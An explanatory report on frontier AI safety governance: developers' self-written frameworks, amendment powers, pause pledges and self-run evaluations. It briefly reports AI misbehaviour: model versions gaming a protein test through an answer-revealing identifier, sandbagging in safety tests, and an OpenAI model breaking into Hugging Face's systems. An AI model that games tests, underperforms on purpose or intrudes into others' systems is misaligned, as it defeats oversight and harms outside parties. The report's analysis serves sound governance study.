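# Concentration of safety authority in frontier AI developers: self-written frameworks, self-run evaluations and outside access

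## Who sets, tests and enforces safety limits on frontier AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. All three have published safety frameworks, which are policies that list the model capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Each company also runs most of the tests against its own framework, decides whether to release the model, and controls much of what outsiders can find out. These powers together make up safety authority, most of which developers currently hold.

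Legislators have begun to intervene. California, for instance, now obliges large developers to publish a framework, but the thresholds in it remain the company's own. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), reprints the clause, which covers thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". (METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models, and it helped to invent these frameworks.)

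"Frontier AI" has no exact, agreed definition. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term for general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They define it by capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk. Their definition of developers includes companies that substantially extend someone else's model, for example by training it further.

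### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer is about to train a new model, M.

Before M existed, the company's employees worked out threat models, meaning plausible routes by which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. For each one they wrote a limit, called a threshold, which is the level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. One threshold for M might be that it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests for misuse, monitoring users, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The company's board then approved the framework. Anthropic (2023) said when it announced its first framework that its board had approved it,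 and that any change would need the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in the company's own governance structure.

A team of employees runs evaluations during training and again before release. These are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For M's biology threshold, the team might have specialists mark its answers to long laboratory questions, then give two groups of novices the same planning task, one group with M and one with a search engine. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability through tools, prompts, extra training or repeated attempts. A team that spends only an afternoon with a poor prompt will get a lower score than a team that tests the same model thoroughly. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned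 to test versions of a model specially trained for the misuse in question, and to run the same tests with and without safeguards.

Somebody then has to judge what the scores mean. The threshold is significant help to a novice, while the score might be 61 per cent on a set of questions, and no formula converts one into the other. METR points out that some frameworks, notably those of xAI and Magic, rely more on benchmark scores. In M's case an internal committee judges the results and advises the executives. OpenAI's 2023 plan was similar, with a Preparedness team that ran the tests and reported to a Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company.

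Before releasing M, the developer may let outsiders evaluate it. An external evaluator is an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. State evaluation bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar work for governments, but most cannot approve or block a release. The developer decides how early outsiders see M and which version they see. Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public information usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

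When the executives release M, the company's engineers may already have been using it for weeks (internal deployment), and outsiders may not have known it existed. The directors may be able to reverse the executives' decision. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) describes such a power at OpenAI. The developer releases M with a system card, which summarises its tests and safety decisions. Employees write the card and choose which results to include, and readers can't easily tell what they left out.

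### Five functions, and what independence would mean for each

M's passage to the market involved five kinds of act. In principle a different body could perform each of them.

| Function | What it covers | What independence would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | Writing the threshold and the safeguards that go with it, and amending both | Someone with no stake in M's release writes the threshold, or has to consent before the company loosens it |
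| Testing | Choosing, running and scoring the evaluations, including the elicitation | The tester picks the methods and does not depend on the developer's goodwill for income or future work |
| Deciding | Judging whether M has crossed the threshold, and whether to use or release it | Someone who gains nothing from release can stop it |
| Disclosing | Choosing which results, incidents and reasons to publish | An outsider can publish findings without the company's approval, apart from details that would themselves be dangerous |
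| Granting access | Choosing who may examine M, how deeply and for how long | A rule or a public body settles who gets in |

Independence in one row does not guarantee independence in another. For example, an external evaluator could test M scrupulously against a threshold the company wrote, give the result to executives who are free to disregard it, and then need their permission to publish. Access matters to all the other rows, because a body that cannot examine M can hardly test it and has little basis for making decisions about it.

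Arguments about self-regulation often confuse independence with competence. Independence concerns motive, meaning whether the people who act stand to gain from a particular answer or depend on someone who does. Competence concerns whether they have the skill, information, time and computing power to get the answer right. Brundage and colleagues find that internal evaluation falls short in both respects. Developers have a limited ability to foresee the outside risks of what they build, and commercial pressure can push a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. They also mention groupthink, which can distort the judgement of people with good motives.

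These faults need different remedies, and fixing one can worsen the other. The biology team at M's developer knows how its colleagues trained the model and can retrain a copy to stop refusing. A university laboratory with only the public version is far more independent, but if it finds nothing alarming, that may be because M refused to answer. Moving the test to the laboratory without giving it the developer's level of access would make the result more impartial but quite possibly less reliable.

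However, the companies are not better placed on every question. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), UK ministers argued that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. There is some evidence that outside testers add skill as well as independence. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by AISI and CAISI that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This seems to support outside testing, but it is weaker evidence about independence, since the companies still chose how to respond. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which do this sort of testing, so they have some interest in the demand for it.

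### The comparison with medicines

Medicines regulation divides the same functions differently. The manufacturer designs, pays for and runs the clinical trials, so the interested party does most of the testing, as in AI. But a public regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, sets the standard of evidence, reviews the plan before the company tries a new drug on people, inspects trial sites and records, and grants or refuses the licence the company needs to sell the drug. In 2023 Anthropic compared its framework to the pre-market testing of cars and aircraft. The comparison is fair for testing but not for the limits themselves, which public authorities set for cars and aircraft and Anthropic set for its own models.

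The comparison with drug regulation fails in several places. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, whereas M is a general-purpose system that its developer will keep altering after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about such a system can become misleading within days or weeks. A drug regulator also knows roughly which harms to look for, but M's testers may find an ability that nobody intended. In a statement for the 2023 AI summit, Anthropic asked readers to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous new power. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged a related difference in its first framework, which borrowed its scheme of levels from laboratory biosafety rules. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the upper AI levels concerned systems that nobody had yet built.

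Another difficulty is that a licence at the point of sale would come too late for part of the risk. A drug in a locked warehouse harms nobody, but thieves could copy M's weights before release, or M could do damage while employees use it internally. Clinical trials also rest on settled statistical methods, and evaluations of AI models do not yet have an equivalent. The UK government conceded at the outset that its institute's tests might miss the limits of a model's capabilities and that the institute would not designate any system "safe".

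### How the arrangement arose

The present division of labour took shape over about eight months in 2023 and 2024. ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR, developed the idea of a framework tied to capability thresholds, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy set security and deployment precautions for each level of dangerous capability. In that first version, Anthropic committed to pause scaling whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle, and to define each further level before training models that would bring it within reach. The company described the policy as its current best guess.

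Five weeks later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), told an audience at the Royal Society that the country should not rely on AI developers "marking their own homework". He said developers do not always understand what their models could become capable of and have an incentive to build the best ones fastest. Yet he declined to rush into regulation because, he argued, nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Instead, he wanted a state institute to test models and build up that understanding.

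The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) claimed that until then only the developers had tested the safety of new models. His government's founding paper for the institute stated more cautiously that a small number of private organisations did this work, that most evaluations were done inside the top companies, and that no outside party could verify the results. Ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, agreed to collaborate on testing. China signed the summit's general declaration but does not appear among them.

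The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the agreed division of roles. Developers were responsible for the work to "devise and conduct safety testing", and governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that external evaluations happened. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), and the United States announced its own, the forerunner of CAISI. The British institute would not be a regulator or be responsible for release decisions. The state therefore took on some of the testing, while developers continued to set the limits and make release decisions.

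The companies also controlled access to their models, which soon caused problems. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models would be tested, or when. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to give the British institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

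OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023. Only a few companies had such frameworks in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

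The wording, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves in full, leaves all five functions in the companies' hands:

- They set the thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".
- They assess whether a model has breached a threshold, taking outside evaluations into account, again as appropriate.
- They go ahead only if they themselves judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold.
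- They report publicly on what they have done, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.
- They explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The voluntary commitment contains no penalties and names nobody to check compliance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it, but said in a comment for the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who also welcomed it, expected more from publicity, which would help people judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

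Four more companies joined later. In December 2025, well after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The twelve included ten of the original sixteen signatories, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight included conditions under which the company would halt development.

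## How developers write and amend their own safety frameworks

The published frameworks vary in length and firmness, but most have the same parts: risk domains (the kinds of catastrophe the developer watches for), thresholds, tests, safeguards, conditions for halting and usually an amendment procedure. Outside graders give their highest ratings to the frameworks of Anthropic, which publishes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, 8 July), and OpenAI, which publishes the *Preparedness Framework* (2025; version 2, 15 April).

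### The parts of a framework

OpenAI tracks three risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up research on AI itself. It tracks a domain only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The measurability requirement excludes dangers for which nobody has yet built a good test. OpenAI puts several of these on a separate research list with lighter requirements, including sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

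Developers' frameworks cover different domains. Anthropic has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems entrusted with sensitive work, and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, the first domain in which OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached its highest threshold (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the company's third framework, which widened its list of domains. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that only Google DeepMind covered all four domains they looked for.

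The thresholds are mostly written in prose, and their strictness depends on a few adjectives and adverbs. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help beyond what they would have without the model. Suppose that in a trial, novices using a model complete 40 per cent of a planning task and novices using a search engine complete 25 per cent. The company decides whether that 15-point difference is "significant" or "meaningful", and what counts as a basic technical background.

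Some thresholds are worded more tightly, with a fixed date for comparison. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. If the baseline were always the previous year's models, a developer could add a little danger each year and still find that each new model made no significant difference.

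Anthropic comes closest to giving a number in its threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The company will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold (3 × 3). Because yearly gains multiply, a year at double speed would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9). However, the baseline is the rate expected without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe once researchers use AI every day.

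OpenAI sets a different threshold for the same danger. Its Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or one model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would therefore react to a fivefold increase in speed and the other company to a doubling, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the companies measure progress differently.

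Developers rely on judgment as well as test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have done so, but its final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in October 2024. Since then, its staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, using whatever evidence they think best. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is probably true, but it means the directors no longer approve the tests before the results are known.

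A company can promise particular safeguards or a particular level of safety. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, vetting of users exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security controls. For automated research, its policy lists its own plans in one column and what the entire industry should do in another. Under the industry column, developers should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic suggests controls that would also bind the chief executive. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, full logs of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and an external review, but it declines to guarantee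 a level of safety unilaterally.

OpenAI promises that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and gives examples of measures that it says are not a definitive checklist. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version's clearer structure and its attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but objects that OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn’t much of a commitment".

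At the High level of OpenAI's framework, the company will not deploy a model until the safeguards are sufficient. At the Critical level, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not written by April 2025. Writing that standard would bring OpenAI closer to ending a halt, but it should not be enough, because the framework also requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, it remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives.

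### Who can change the text

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety policy, propose amendments to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no stated veto. The officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions under it. Anthropic must log the changes in each new version and publish it no later than the day it takes effect, so the rule would allow the company to publish a weaker threshold on the same day it began to apply. Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them since February.

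OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and considers whether to recommend updates to the company's safety framework. Executives can accept or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. None of the framework's five main sections sets a notice period for amendments or requires anyone outside the company to agree to them. Stelling and colleagues quote the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" from Google DeepMind's framework as an example of language that leaves the company wide discretion.

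In one reported case, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. This does not establish that xAI removed the thresholds because of the results. But a draft carries no obligation, and outsiders have no way to find out why the company removed them.

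Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal duties. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California law, although OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. A company with two documents may be able to amend the more ambitious one without changing the one that regulators read.

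### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The pledge to pause in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy applied regardless of what its rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the pledge covered deployment as well as development. The October 2024 rewrite kept the commitment, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it.

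Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others continue with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

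It replaced the old pledge with three promises that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
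| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

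The table leaves out what looks like the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It also has not promised to delay if a model crosses only a weapons threshold, though its commitment to keep the ASL-3 protections still applies. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit, and it now writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases outside the table. Because this is a statement of intention, outsiders cannot use it to show that the company has broken a promise.

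The Future of Life Institute's graders described the weakening of pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. This criticism seems right about the pledge but less fair to the rest of Anthropic's rewrite, which added several commitments about how the company would explain itself. Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports, and to obtaining explicit approval from both the board and the trust whenever it relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers.

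Anthropic's reasoning also supports a narrower change than the one it made. If pausing is harmful when reckless rivals are close behind, the company could have kept the pledge and added an exception for that case. Instead it removed the general rule and listed the cases in which it would still be bound. A defender might answer that Anthropic often won't be able to tell which case it is in, and that the old rule would have required it to stop even when stopping did harm.

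The rewrite also greatly raised the level of automation that could require Anthropic to delay. The previous policy set a threshold at the point where a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The new policy took effect two weeks later. The current version has no entry-level threshold and refers instead to replacing the entire research staff or doubling progress. Anthropic must still report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which was the main concern behind the old threshold.

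### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under an exception in its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements in a domain if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that domain without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

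The last two conditions give outsiders something to check, but OpenAI makes all the other judgements itself. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's should prevent two companies that both follow such a clause from undercutting each other in turn. But if a third company with no such rule releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a lot and still be more protective than that company.

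When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other things. If it gave that baseline a lot of weight, it might accept weaker safeguards without formally adjusting anything. It also wouldn't have to meet the conditions on public acknowledgement and on staying ahead of the rival, which appear only in the competitor clause.

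Even so, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's promises when the company does not know what its rivals are doing. In that case OpenAI cannot confirm the scenario, so its requirements stay in place, whereas Anthropic lacks the clear or strong evidence that would oblige it to delay and is free to proceed. This lack of information appears to be normal. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Anthropic also expects that in many cases it will lack the information to determine which of its scenarios applies.

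On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it disclosed that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is doing so because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but OpenAI said the new measures were not solely a response to the breach.

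OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it placed Astra at that level on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. The changes it has described since August are mainly changes of practice:

- A new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put its cost at about 20 per cent in computing overhead.
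- OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, as it explained in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and monitors all internal use of models that work with tools.
- It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

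All of these are stricter than what came before. It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the new framework or will keep the competitor clause. Who remains to apply the framework is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies disbanding it.

### Grading the texts

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, taken from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each heading, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be.

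Each criterion received one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 meant the company did not mention the matter, 50 meant it covered the matter moderately but with important gaps, and 100 meant it met the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher gave the initial scores under the first three headings, and another gave those for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published its reasons with the scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

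The grades from the Future of Life Institute in the right-hand column come from a different exercise a few months later.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Governance only | Future of Life Institute: safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
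| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | not graded |

The median overall score is 18 per cent, partly because the researchers used criteria that they call aspirational and that come from industries with decades of practice. A more informative figure is the "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matches the best company on each criterion. It is 54 per cent, three times the median. At least one developer has already published each commitment in that framework, so it is hard to argue that the commitments are impossible.

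The gap between the peer ceiling and the median score is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is 20. The median score for having an executive risk officer is zero. Only Anthropic, at 75 per cent, described such a post in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent for mentioning something close to it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which employees outside the safety team check whether the company follows its own rules. Neither measure requires any advance in the science of AI, so the immaturity of that science is a much weaker excuse here than in risk analysis, where even the peer ceiling is only 39 per cent.

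Two of the leading scores come with caveats. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the pledge to pause. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third.

Scoring a framework's text also reveals little about a company's conduct, because a detailed document scores well even if the company ignores it, and careful practices that the document leaves out earn no credit. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's tests and properties) despite having committed to share evaluation results. Their method also gives credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could score well for a clear threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous. Anthropic's review of its policy's first year disclosed lapses that a reader of the policy alone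 would miss. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

The Future of Life Institute tried to look beyond the text. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, of which safety frameworks are one. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven reviewers then graded each domain from A to F, each choosing how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The reviewers were:

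- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford
- David Krueger of the University of Montreal, formerly a research director at the UK's AISI
- Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal
- Yi Zeng of Renmin University
- Sneha Revanur, founder of the campaign group Encode

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

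Both assessments rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks highest, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute judged frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. The index is also harder to check, because the seven grades behind a B- are confidential, while readers can dispute any of SaferAI's 780 scores. Some of the reviewers, and the institute itself, campaign for stricter control of AI. Their grades aren't necessarily wrong, but this is a reason to rely more on the specific faults they identify than on the letter grades.

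### Do the amendments fit the case for self-revision?

Developers have a reasonable case for writing and revising these documents themselves, because people who watch the research every day are well placed to notice gaps in them. They set the thresholds before the systems existed, and some turned out to be badly placed. In 2023 Anthropic planned to require stronger safeguards once a model showed a certain ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later it concluded that this level of ability did not justify them, and turned the threshold into a prompt for further tests. Anthropic also corrected its definition of accelerated research twice in 2026. The July correction dealt with a case few outsiders would have thought of, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would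 not count, because the existing trend would probably continue rather than accelerate.

Developers also benefit from some of the decisions they make about their own frameworks. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its framework, it found that it had missed the three-month interval for evaluations, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is plausible. Still, a company that can extend its own deadline after missing it is under less pressure to meet it than one that has to ask somebody else for an extension.

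The defence applies much less well to the two provisions about competitors. Anthropic dropped its pledge because of a prediction about what other companies would do, not because it had learned something new about its models, and OpenAI's clause also depends on facts about other companies. Developers have no special knowledge of what their competitors are doing or will do, as both companies have more or less admitted. A public body with access to every frontier developer could better judge whether a rival had released a dangerous model without safeguards. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments for safety are adequate.

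OpenAI's conduct in 2026 counts in favour of self-written rules. The company reported possible Critical capability under a threshold it had written itself and stopped work on the model. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Perhaps the Hugging Face break-in would have led to the August pause anyway, but the framework at least gave OpenAI's staff a written threshold to cite. OpenAI is now rewriting that framework as its models cross the thresholds, when it knows the most about them but also has the most to gain from lenient rules.

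The need to revise safety frameworks does not explain why developers change them without advance notice. A company that discovers a danger should be able to tighten its rules the same day, but it could usually wait a month to loosen a threshold or weaken a pledge while outsiders examined the reasons. Anthropic's amendment rule does not distinguish between the two kinds of change.

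## How a developer tests its own model against its own threshold

A threshold such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" has no unit of measurement, so the developer has to decide how to measure it. Its staff choose tasks that stand in for the danger, try to get the model's best performance on them, decide how many attempts to allow, score the answers, set a pass mark and interpret the result. Any of these choices can change whether the model is judged to have crossed the threshold.

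In a hypothetical case, a developer decides that a model crosses its cyber threshold at 50 per cent success on a set of hacking tasks. The team writes 20 tasks, and the model, given one attempt at each, solves nine. That is 45 per cent, which is under the threshold. But 20 tasks are a small sample of those the team might have written. The 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of underlying success rates that fit the result, runs from about 26 to 66 per cent, so the model could be well below or well above the threshold. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would run from about 40 to 50 per cent.

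### Tasks and elicitation

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a novice to release a pathogen, so testers measure part of the work instead. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes laboratory skill as one of the main obstacles for novices, especially the practical know-how that people rarely write down. OpenAI therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory problems. If obtaining the materials is the harder obstacle, a high score on these questions overstates the danger.

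Test tasks also become less reliable over time. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI responded by building a private test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. In another test, on protein binding, some interim versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from an identifier that contained the phrase "single_true", and OpenAI is retiring that test.

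A developer may also drop a test because it has become too easy for its models. Astra scored above the pass mark on three of the four laboratory sets, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three. That seems reasonable if the two sets no longer distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it would change the result from three of four above the pass mark to one of two. In the invented example, the team might conclude that two of the 11 tasks the model failed were broken. Removing them would raise the score from 9 out of 20 to 9 out of 18, which is exactly 50 per cent.

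Elicitation matters because a test score is only a lower bound on ability. Testers can write better instructions or build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it run programs, keep notes and check its own work. They can also give the model more time and more reasoning, or use a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. OpenAI used such a version for its tests of the most dangerous biological abilities. On a protein test where it gave scores for both versions, the ordinary one did slightly better (0.40 against 0.35), and OpenAI made the cautious choice of reporting the higher figure.

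In its most demanding cyber test, OpenAI told Astra to break into a widely used browser. Astra had web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem), but no hints from the supervising experts. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped the test after a day. They then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections and asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

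*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post that criticises Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one test when run with an experimental scaffold. The test's threshold was 100-fold, and a 300-fold speed-up corresponded to about 40 hours of expert work.

Thorough elicitation takes staff time and computing power, and if it uncovers a dangerous capability, the developer may have to delay a product. A developer therefore has some reason to stop early, and readers of a system card can't easily tell whether it did. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of automated research and misaligned behaviour, but it gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment, which covers elicitation, trials with human participants and outside testing.

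### Attempts, scoring and pass marks

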